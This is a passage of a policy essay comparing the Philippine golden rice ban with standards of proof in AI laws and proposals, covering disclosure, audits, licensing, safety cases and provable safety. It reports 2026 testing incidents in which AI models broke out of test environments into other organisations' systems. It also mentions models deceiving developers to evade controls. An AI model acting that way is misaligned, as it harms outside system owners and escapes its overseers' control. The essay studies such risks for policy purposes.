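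Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle seem to give clear advice because people notice some hazards and overlook others. People also mind a new loss more than a missed gain, and they tend to trust whatever seems natural. Yellow rice from a laboratory therefore attracts more attention than continuing vitamin A deficiency.

Sunstein's objection does not affect the permissive rule, which allows a government to consider the harm on both sides. It defeats the proof-first rule if that rule applies to bans as well as products. If the rule applies only to products, its defenders need to explain why bans are exempt. Sunstein still accepts a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes.

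### Two attempts to repair the principle

Stephen Gardiner, in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), defended a limited use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for everything, maximin is absurd, because crossing a road could kill you and staying at home is usually safer. Gardiner confined it to cases that meet four conditions, three of them from the philosopher John Rawls:

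- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes they cannot accept;
- the outcomes they are comparing are realistic.

Golden rice meets the conditions of this test poorly. Some of the harms that witnesses described did lack reliable probabilities, but the condition about gains depends on who is eating the rice. A well-fed shopper in Manila would gain almost nothing from it and could reasonably refuse it, while a child who eats little besides rice may gain a great deal. The worst outcome of the cautious option for that child is blindness or death, so it guarantees the child nothing worth having.

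Maximin might still apply if the petitioners could show that other foods or vitamin supplements will reach these children anyway, because the gain from the rice would then be small. The judges heard evidence on this factual question but did not decide it.

Daniel Steel answers the objection more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires a precaution to be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the standard of evidence and harm that justifies it does not also rule it out. Efficiency means preferring the less costly options among the precautions that pass this test.

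If the standard is "scientifically plausible" harm, as in the Philippine definition, both contamination by golden rice and continued vitamin A deficiency under a ban meet it, so the ban fails the consistency test. A stricter standard might exclude the disputed benefit of the rice, but it would probably also exclude much of the evidence against the rice, since no witness reported harm from golden rice itself. The ban passes the test only if the evidence that the rice causes serious harm is stronger than the evidence that withholding it does, and the judges did not compare the two.

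Smaller precautions are better because they address the contamination that the petitioners feared without withholding the rice from everybody. Debal Deb, who testified against the crops, cited IRRI as saying that wind carries rice pollen 110 metres. A rule could keep golden rice further than that from other varieties. Government lawyers said that it would grow in irrigated lowlands anyway, far from the highlands where farmers plant most heirloom rice. Russell Reinke, testifying for PhilRice, said that standard seed hygiene could minimise mixing. Some risk would remain, because none of these measures would stop farmers from saving and swapping seed.

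### The case against the crops, in the petitioners' terms

MASIPAG's members start from who bears the risk and who has to prove it, and would not accept that the dispute is about weighing a small risk against a large benefit. Teodoro Mendoza told the judges that when farmers reported allergies after walking through fields of modified corn, the Bureau of Plant Industry asked them to prove that the corn was responsible. The best argument for shifting the burden of proof to the developer is that it has the seed, the data and a laboratory, while the farmers have no laboratory to test their claim.

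They also doubted that officials had assessed the rice carefully. Medina said the developer had answered "not applicable" to 44 of the 48 questions on the health impact questionnaire for golden rice. That figure is less damning if the questions were written for factories or dams, but it would worry anyone who had been told that the assessment was thorough. Alfie Pulumbarit of MASIPAG added that the Department of Agriculture had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated modified crops.

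Golden rice could ruin an organic farmer even if it were safe to eat. Two organic farmers, Mael Jethel Kapunan and Jocelyn Jamandron, testified that they could lose their organic certificates because of contamination. Neither insurance nor any liability scheme would cover the loss.

The critics differed in what would have satisfied them. Mendoza asked for specific studies of unintended traits, composition, and long-term and sublethal effects. A developer could carry these out, so Mendoza was asking for more evidence, not certainty. Others wanted something no study could provide. Kapunan said he would still oppose the rice even if there were insurance and a complaints system. After the ruling, MASIPAG spoke of the "inherent risks" of modified crops and called golden rice and Bt eggplant "unwanted, unnecessary", in a statement included in GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice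 and Bt eggplant must be stopped*. It wanted farmers to control their own seed and move towards ecological farming.

That is a serious position about what kind of agriculture the country should have. But it does not depend on the answers to any safety questions, so the precautionary principle is the wrong way to decide it.

### The scientists' reply

Ricardo Lantican, a plant scientist who holds the Philippines' highest scientific honour, had criticised this use of precaution in January 2016, after the Supreme Court's first decision on Bt eggplant. In InterAksyon's *SC verdict stunts research for food security, says savant* (2016), he argued that "absolute or full certainty of safety is a non-existing state in nature". He also thought the justices had asked about food safety at the wrong stage, since the case concerned field trials, and he objected that they had treated a worldwide debate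 about genetically modified organisms as evidence of uncertainty about Bt eggplant.

This last objection is the most useful, and it applies to the golden rice ruling too. A court can learn very little about rice that makes beta-carotene from a dispute about herbicide-resistant corn. Lantican's supporting evidence, that farmers were growing Bt corn on 750,000 hectares without a single reported case of harm, is weaker. The petitioners answered in 2023 that people who do not look for harm will not find any, and the testimony about monitoring partly supported them.

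In 2024, agricultural scientists in the national science academy said that the continuing delay was "causing more harm than good", as Navarro (2024) reported, and by the end of April 50 of the academy's members had signed their statement. They wrote that "millions die and more suffer" from the harmful effects of the technologies that the new crops would replace. They didn't separate golden rice from eggplant or the Philippines from the rest of the world, so their claim can't be used to estimate the harm caused by the ruling. But they did make the argument that the judges left out, that waiting also harms people.

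### Precaution in arguments about AI

Writers on AI disagree about precaution partly because its defenders and critics have different rules in mind. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm arrives.

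*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* defends the permissive rule. It argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation leads governments to neglect some risks, and notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay regulation. It proposes regulation that produces evidence, such as requiring companies to register models and report incidents. Sunstein's objection has little force against this proposal, because requiring an incident report does not take a useful product away from anyone.

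Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further and argue that states have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and on precaution in environmental law. The duty would turn the permission in Principle 15 into an obligation, much as Rule 20 did for Philippine courts. States would still decide how much evidence a developer has to produce.

The clearest proof-first proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that the work can be done safely and controllably. The golden rice case shows that a finding of consensus depends heavily on whose views are counted. The judges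 found no consensus after hearing a few experts chosen by the two sides, and a survey of the relevant scientists might have given a different answer.

The proposal has a defence that the golden rice ban lacks. It covers one kind of system and leaves other AI available, so its supporters can say that people would still get many of the benefits. If they are right, the proposal comes much closer to meeting Gardiner's condition about gains than the ban did for children who eat mostly rice. But it doesn't meet that condition if only superintelligence could cure certain diseases.

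Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of precaution in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. For example, restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate power in a few hands. This is Sunstein's objection, except that the harm caused by precaution is concentrated power rather than vitamin A deficiency. They prefer to make society more resilient, and they also want governments to collect better evidence about AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* takes a similar position on collecting evidence, although the two works explicitly disagree about the precautionary principle.

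Other critics make the opposite mistake. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and compared such preventable deaths to murder. He treats the future benefits of AI as settled while dismissing its possible harms as speculation. Steel's consistency test rules that out for the same reason it rules out the golden rice ban. Critics have to apply the same standard of evidence to a model's harms and to the lives it might save, and a short delay for testing would then be much easier to justify than an indefinite ban or no testing.

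## What AI laws and proposals ask developers to show

American laws on frontier AI require developers to publish what they have done about the risks, but do not yet require anyone to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Legislators, companies and researchers have proposed much stricter standards, up to mathematical proof. To compare these laws and proposals, we need to know who must show what to whom, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if they fail to show it. The consequences of failure matter because a rule enforced only by fines cannot keep a model off the market if its developer is willing to pay them.

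### Disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text as *California SB 53* (2025). The law places heavier duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside assessors. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

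The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

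The law does not require the developer to show that the risk is small. The developer sets its own thresholds, so a company could announce that it tolerates a fairly large risk, release the model and still comply. It may not mislead the public about the risk or ignore its own framework. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.law), the penalty for either is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Even for the smallest company with the heavier duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

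In 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, forbade releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier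 AI Developers* (2026) explains. The final version does not require third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell to $1 million.

The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and is stricter than California's law in two ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This requirement applies unusually early for an AI rule, but the statement only has to identify the company and its owners.

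The European Union's AI Act requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer must evaluate such a model, partly by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. A company that signs its safety chapter sets criteria for acceptable risk and promises to proceed with a model only if it meets them. The company then sends the European Commission's AI Office a report, normally by the day of release, that justifies its conclusion that the model meets the criteria and describes foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic,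 which makes the Claude models, signed the code, but Meta refused to.

This comes closer to a burden of proof than anything in the American state laws, because the developer has to argue its case to an official who may disagree. But the official does not have to agree before the release, and the Commission's remedies come afterwards. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

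### Outside checking

Under a disclosure law, the public mostly has to take the developer's word. Illinois tried to fix this with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in January 2028, each large developer will have to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

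The auditor will check whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that follows a lax framework should pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Even so, an audit would partly address the golden rice judges' complaint that the government had left monitoring to developers and the public.

Illinois's law otherwise resembles California's and New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together are a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

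Two voluntary agreements from the autumn of 2026 also provide for outside checks. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord a developer should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor that checks them again, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

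The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They must also support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence also adds "as appropriate" and limits the duty to what is consistent with existing practices, so a developer that had never let outsiders test its models could probably sign without changing anything. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacks teeth.

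One commitment in the Paris text is firmer. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". No regulator would decide when to use them. The Dutch list of signatories has nine states and nine companies, among them Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. (Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gives six states and ten companies, and notes that others may still join.)

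### Government power to stop a model

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that moves the US federal government towards reviewing AI models before release. He had postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks earlier (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review of the most powerful models. The signed order cut this to 30 days after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Letting officials review a model does not in itself give them the power to block its release.

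US Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would let the government block the release of certain AI models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. When *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks in September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should test the models.

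Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures to determine what a developer has to assess and disclose, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when officials may act. The danger would also have to be imminent, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which quotes critics who objected that technology firms would be dictating an acceptable body count.

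Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further in his own essays. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compares frontier models to aeroplanes and proposes that government agencies or licensed private organisations test each model for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

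By the end of November Amodei wanted that power to reach inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
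- Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
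- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The standard for blocking a model is "unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei did not quantify it, though he wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. He clearly did not mean that any risk is unacceptable, since he conceded in the same essay that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" and rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. But an undefined standard can become stricter in practice, as "proof of safety" might in the Philippines.

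This plan also doesn't make clear who would bear the burden of proof. The June essay first says that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that the developer must show that its model meets them. A few lines later, it says that the government may block a model if someone determines that it presents unacceptable risks, which suggests that the government must show the danger. If the tests are inconclusive, the model would be blocked under the first version but could be released under the second.

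A company that needs a licence can't release its model until the regulator approves it, whereas a regulator that only has the power to block must act to stop a release. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced general-purpose models in 2023, and others have looked to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s approval of medicines as a model. A drug company has to show that its product is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The FDA weighs the benefits against the risks, and it approves some cancer drugs with severe side effects because the disease is worse.

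Even drug approval, the model for the strictest licensing schemes, does not require full scientific certainty. Regulators also consider a drug's benefits, whereas the golden rice judges did not consider the benefits of the rice.

Carpenter and Ezell gave several reasons in *An FDA for AI?* why the approach might suit AI poorly. A pill is a well-defined product, but a developer can modify a model after release, and other companies can build it into their own products. Regulators know roughly what harms to look for in a drug trial, but AI may cause some harms that nobody has thought to test for. Risks can also spread from one system to another. They think that better testing methods and experience with lighter regulation could reduce some of these difficulties.

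### The burden on the developer

Akash Wasil and co-authors proposed in *Affirmative Safety* (2024) that developers of high-risk AI should have to show, before they proceed, that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence could include the model's behaviour, its internal workings and how the company trained it, as well as security practices and emergency plans.

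This rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer and also sets a standard of proof, which the golden rice judges did not set. Suppose the threshold for some disaster were one chance in a million per year. A developer who showed the chance was one in ten million would pass, even though the disaster could still happen and some experts might object to the model. Someone would have to choose the threshold and justify it.

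Developers in other hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, often present this kind of evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument applies only to that use. For example, if a developer argues that a model is safe for answering customers' questions because it has no internet access, that argument would not cover a version that can send emails and run programs. Similarly, a biosafety permit for a field trial does not allow anyone to sell the harvest.

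A few researchers want mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, describes a method with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that a forbidden outcome cannot happen, or only that its probability stays below some bound.

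A proof that a system is safe "according to the world model" is only as reliable as that model. For example, a proof that golden rice cannot contaminate heirloom varieties might assume that wind carries pollen at most 110 metres and that every heirloom field is further away than that. The proof could be flawless and the rice could still spread, because farmers swap seed and the model omits this. Dalrymple and co-authors acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the model, so their approach offers certainty about what follows from the model, but only ordinary scientific confidence that the model matches the world.

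Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for something stricter in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They proposed to build advanced AI so that it provably meets human requirements, and to run it on hardware that would refuse any program that arrived without the necessary proof. They called this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI of human-level generality. If a legislature adopted their proposal as a condition of release, it would come closer to requiring certainty than any law or bill described here. (Whether developers could produce such proofs for today's models is a separate matter.)

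The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes public support and broad scientific consensus on safety a condition for the whole field. It names no regulator, no threshold and no body to declare that a consensus exists. Consensus is a weaker requirement than certainty, since scientists can agree that something is very probably safe. But a company cannot meet this condition by testing its own model well. It has to wait for its critics to change their minds, much as PhilRice had to answer for a disagreement among experts that its trials could not settle.

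No AI law now in force requires certainty that a model is safe, and neither does any proposal that would let a government stop a model.

### The stage at which a rule applies

Philippine rules apply to a modified crop well before anyone sells it. AI has stages roughly comparable to containment, field trials and commercial growing, although the rules for it are concentrated near the end:

| Stage for AI | Nearest stage for a crop | What a large developer must do under US state law | What stricter proposals would add |
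|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tests in containment | Identify itself to New York (from 2027) | Risk assessment and a government power to stop training (Amodei); a ban, for superintelligence |
| Internal use | Field trial | Send California summaries of its risk assessments, usually every three months | Risk assessment, outside evaluators on site and a power to stop the use (Amodei) |
| Limited release | Pilot growing | Publish a report on the model and its risks | Testing and a power to block release |
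| General release | Commercial growing | The same report | A licence, or a safety case that a regulator accepts |

Internal use of an AI model resembles a field trial, though this is the least obvious of the comparisons. A plant in a field trial is outdoors but not yet for sale. Similarly, an unreleased model that writes a company's software or runs its experiments is doing real work before customers can use it. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, but the developer sends its summaries of those risks to a state emergency office in confidence.

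Limited release is also a recognised stage in practice. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly in the spring of 2026 because, Anthropic said, the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software. No law required Anthropic to withhold it. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report once it makes a model available to a third party for use, but not if it shares the model mainly for evaluation.

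Between July and September 2026, three companies disclosed incidents that show why the earlier stages matter. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Mascellino reported that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond the test environment.

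The harm to the owners of those systems did not depend on a model's public release, so a licence for general release could not have prevented it. A law that required more testing could make such incidents more common unless it also required developers to contain the tests properly.

Crop regulators have long understood that tests need rules. The permits for the Bt eggplant trials required workers to destroy leftover plants. The developers reasonably called food safety irrelevant at that stage, because the concern was whether anything could escape from the field. For an AI model under test, the equivalent concern is whether it can reach outside systems, and a developer can produce evidence about that without showing that the model is safe for the public.

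California's law would probably not have required the companies to report these break-ins. Under the law, a stolen or altered model or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this substantially increases catastrophic risk. A model that enters a stranger's computer during a test, injures nobody and hides nothing from its developer meets none of these conditions. Anthropic said it had found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

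The White House accord addresses the problem only through a voluntary commitment by companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, during training or after release. Amodei's plan would go further by requiring developers to disclose serious incidents and letting the government intervene before release. Of the schemes that give a regulator power over a model, it best fits what went wrong in 2026.

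### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. Sceptics had made similar complaints in June, when Anthropic warned about self-improving AI within days of filing confidentially to go public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train".

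Golden rice gives the charge some support. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, has long complained that only large companies can afford approval, which leaves out public institutions working on crops for the poor. A testing requirement for AI could have the same effect if it covered universities and small firms.

The existing laws mostly avoid this, because any company that can pay for 10^26 operations can also afford an audit, and California's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. The effect of a speed limit is harder to judge because, depending on how legislators wrote it, it could hold back the leading company and let others catch up, or stop a challenger from overtaking it.

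Amodei replies that voluntary restraint fails if one company refuses to join. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote, in a passage Stanton quotes. He also points to delays that Anthropic has accepted. The company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. These delays are a real but small sacrifice, and they don't show that the company's preferred law would be a good one.

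The company's motives don't settle that question. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, while critics of its October draft think the draft would give the government too little power to act. Both could be right about Anthropic's interests, because a company might favour both rules that burden its rivals and a high threshold for blocking its own models. It is more useful to look at who would write the tests, who would pay for them and whether a small developer could pass.

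Other critics want light rules regardless of who proposes them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for regulation that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Amodei made part of the case for light rules in June, when he acknowledged that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also said Anthropic had supported only transparency rules in earlier years because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. The testing incidents support him on at least one point, because they show that developers have failed to contain models during tests.

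Congress is unlikely to enact his plan soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If negotiators kept that clause and weakened the rest to avoid a veto, American developers could have to show less than they do now.

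## What counts as showing that a crop or an AI model is safe

People who call a product safe can mean different things. A proof of safety rules out harm altogether. Evidence of acceptable risk shows that harm is rare enough or mild enough by some benchmark. "No evidence of harm" means only that nobody has found any, so its value as evidence depends on how carefully people looked.

The research on golden rice mixes these claims. Oliva, Cueto-Reaño and colleagues write in *Molecular characterization and safety assessment of biofortified provitamin A rice* (2020) that two of the rice's new proteins have no identifiable hazards, that food from the rice is safe, and that it is as safe as food from conventional rice. Philippine rules require only that the rice be as safe as conventional rice. Both local field trials and food studies must support that conclusion before farmers can grow a modified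 crop commercially, according to the Bureau of Plant Industry's *Assessor's Consolidated Report on PhilRice's GR2E Rice Application for Commercial Propagation* (2021).

Ordinary rice would fail a stricter test. The bureau's assessors noted that rice plants can take up arsenic, cadmium, mercury and lead from polluted soil or water, and that a few people are allergic to rice.

### The inserted genes and the new proteins

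Rice endosperm makes a chemical that plants can turn into beta-carotene, but it doesn't convert it. The developers added a maize gene for an enzyme that turns this chemical into phytoene, and a gene from the bacterium *Pantoea ananatis* for an enzyme that turns phytoene into lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes. The rice's own enzymes then convert lycopene into beta-carotene. The developers added a third gene, from *E. coli*, only to identify the plants that had taken up the new DNA.

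Inserting DNA into a working gene can break it, so Oliva and colleagues checked where the added DNA was. They cut up the plant's DNA, searched it with probes that stick to the added genes, and found a single copy of the insert. Sequencing showed that it was on chromosome 3, between two known genes. It matched the sequence they had meant to insert, apart from 34 letters missing at its ends, and it stayed intact as breeders crossed it into three Asian varieties over several generations.

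Inserted DNA can also create accidental reading frames at its edges, which a cell might in principle read as instructions for an unintended protein. GR2E has two such frames. The researchers compared the hypothetical proteins with a database of toxins and with 2,129 known or suspected allergens and found no worrying match. Greenpeace (2020) reasonably objected that a database search can't show whether the plant copies these frames into RNA, the first step in making a protein. The lack of worrying matches makes harm from an unintended protein unlikely, but testing for the RNA would have been more direct.

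The team tested the maize and *Pantoea* enzymes in experiments. Neither protein was intact after 30 seconds in simulated stomach fluid, when the researchers took their first sample. Both enzymes lost their activity after 15 minutes at 55°C, well below the temperature at which people boil rice.

The only result that looks alarming out of context is that part of the *Pantoea* enzyme's sequence resembles enzymes in the venom of kraits, a group of highly venomous snakes. The matching segment holds a common helper molecule, and an enzyme in ordinary rice has a similar match. The resemblance is therefore no more a reason to ban golden rice than to ban ordinary rice.

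Since the bacterium isn't a food, the researchers also fed its enzyme to ten mice, at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Two weeks later, all ten were healthy and had gained weight. Ten mice is a tiny sample, so the test's strength depends on the size of the dose. To estimate how much of the enzyme people would eat, the researchers assumed a daily 12.5 grams of rice per kilogram of body weight, all of it golden rice with the highest enzyme concentration measured in any grain. That comes to 0.85 micrograms of enzyme per kilogram of body weight, and the mice had swallowed at least 115,000 times as much.

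For the *E. coli* protein, Oliva and colleagues relied on safety studies that regulators had already reviewed for modified maize. The bureau's assessors recorded that eight consecutive amino acids in the protein match part of an allergen from an edible frog, and that mice survived doses of up to 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. The mouse result doesn't show whether the protein could cause allergies, because a test for poisoning doesn't detect them.

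### Composition, and what "equivalent" means

B. P. Mallikarjuna Swamy and co-authors published the comparison with ordinary rice in 2019. They grew GR2E beside PSB Rc82, the variety breeders had crossed it into, at four locations in the Philippines over two seasons in 2015 and 2016. They measured protein, fat, fibre, minerals, vitamins and the natural substances in rice that interfere with digestion. Apart from beta-carotene and related pigments, everything they measured fell within the normal range for rice.

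In the bureau's report, the two kinds of rice differed by 10.5 percent in crude fibre in one analysis, and GR2E had about 16 percent more niacin (a B vitamin) and 6.7 percent more stearic acid (a common fat). Differences like these are expected even between identical crops. If researchers compare 60 nutrients and call a difference significant when it would arise by chance one time in 20, about three will appear significant by chance.

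Greenpeace was more worried that the trials had missed real differences. Each trial had three replicate plots, one fewer than the European Food Safety Authority recommends, and the researchers had grown no other commercial varieties alongside to show how much rice normally varies. With too few plots, random variation can hide a real difference and make the rice look equivalent. But the trials were able to detect a 6.7 percent difference in at least one nutrient, stearic acid. The lack of other varieties is a better criticism, because Swamy and co-authors took the normal range from published figures for rice grown in other soils and weather.

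In "Beyond 'Substantial Equivalence'" (1999), Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer objected to the concept of substantial equivalence itself. They complained that nobody had defined how different a modified food could be before it stopped counting as equivalent, and that the concept served as an excuse for skipping toxicology tests. Similar composition was only the starting point of the case for golden rice, and the developers tested the new proteins separately, so the objection is less serious here than it would be if composition were the entire case.

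The assessors used the same comparative method for the environment. They found that GR2E's pollen looked normal and was no more viable than other rice pollen, which mostly dies within about five minutes. The seeds were no more dormant than usual. Beta-carotene in the grain gives a plant no advantage, so there is no obvious way for the gene to turn rice into a weed. This is good evidence about weeds, but it doesn't address the organic farmers' worry about their certificates.

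### Three reviews of one body of data

Australia and New Zealand, which share a food regulator, approved GR2E as food in 2017. Health Canada's *Provitamin A Biofortified Rice Event GR2E (Golden Rice)* (2018) reports that the rice poses no greater risk to human health than rice already on sale in Canada. In May 2018 the FDA told IRRI that it had "no further questions" about food from the rice.

The FDA's letter is weaker than an approval. IRRI sent the agency a summary of its own assessment and concluded that the rice needed no approval before sale. The FDA raised no objection and reminded IRRI that the developer remains responsible for the safety of its food.

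The letter also says that GR2E contains too little beta-carotene to justify a nutrient content claim. This statement, which opponents often quote, is about what a seller may print on a packet in America. It does not address how much a child in Isabela would gain from eating the rice at every meal. Health Canada stated that it had not evaluated whether the rice would help people who lack vitamin A.

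The three favourable reviews are closer to three readings of the same evidence than to three separate pieces of evidence, because all of them relied heavily on data from IRRI. Donald MacKenzie, who ran regulatory affairs at IRRI and received the FDA's letter, and Russell Reinke, who testified for PhilRice, are both co-authors of the 2020 safety paper. This is normal in product regulation and is not a sign of dishonesty. Foreign experts can catch a badly designed test or a wrong inference, but they would have more trouble catching a mislabelled sample.

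The golden rice judges gave great weight to the fact that Philippine assessors read scientific literature and ran no experiments. Most product regulation would fail that standard, because the company usually pays for the tests and the regulator checks them and can ask for more. Health Canada's scientists, for example, also analysed the applicant's data and protocols. Repeating every test in every country would mostly add cost, but it would be better if an independent laboratory repeated a few of the most important ones. The digestion test would be a cheap one to start with.

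### The missing feeding study and the stunted plants

Regulators cleared GR2E without a months-long animal feeding study. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals, several groups cited the lack of feeding tests in an October 2019 letter to the Bureau of Plant Industry. Testbiotech, a Munich institute critical of genetic engineering, had already argued similarly that the Australian and New Zealand review was not "sufficient to demonstrate safety" without toxicology, Sarmiento reported in SciDev.Net.

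Oliva and colleagues reply that a 90-day rodent trial was not mandatory in the countries where IRRI hoped to release the rice. That addresses only the legal requirement, not whether the rice is safe. A better reply is that such a trial can't test doses as high as the mouse test did. Researchers can give a mouse 115,000 times the normal dose of a purified protein, but a rat that eats nothing but rice eats only a little more of it than some people do.

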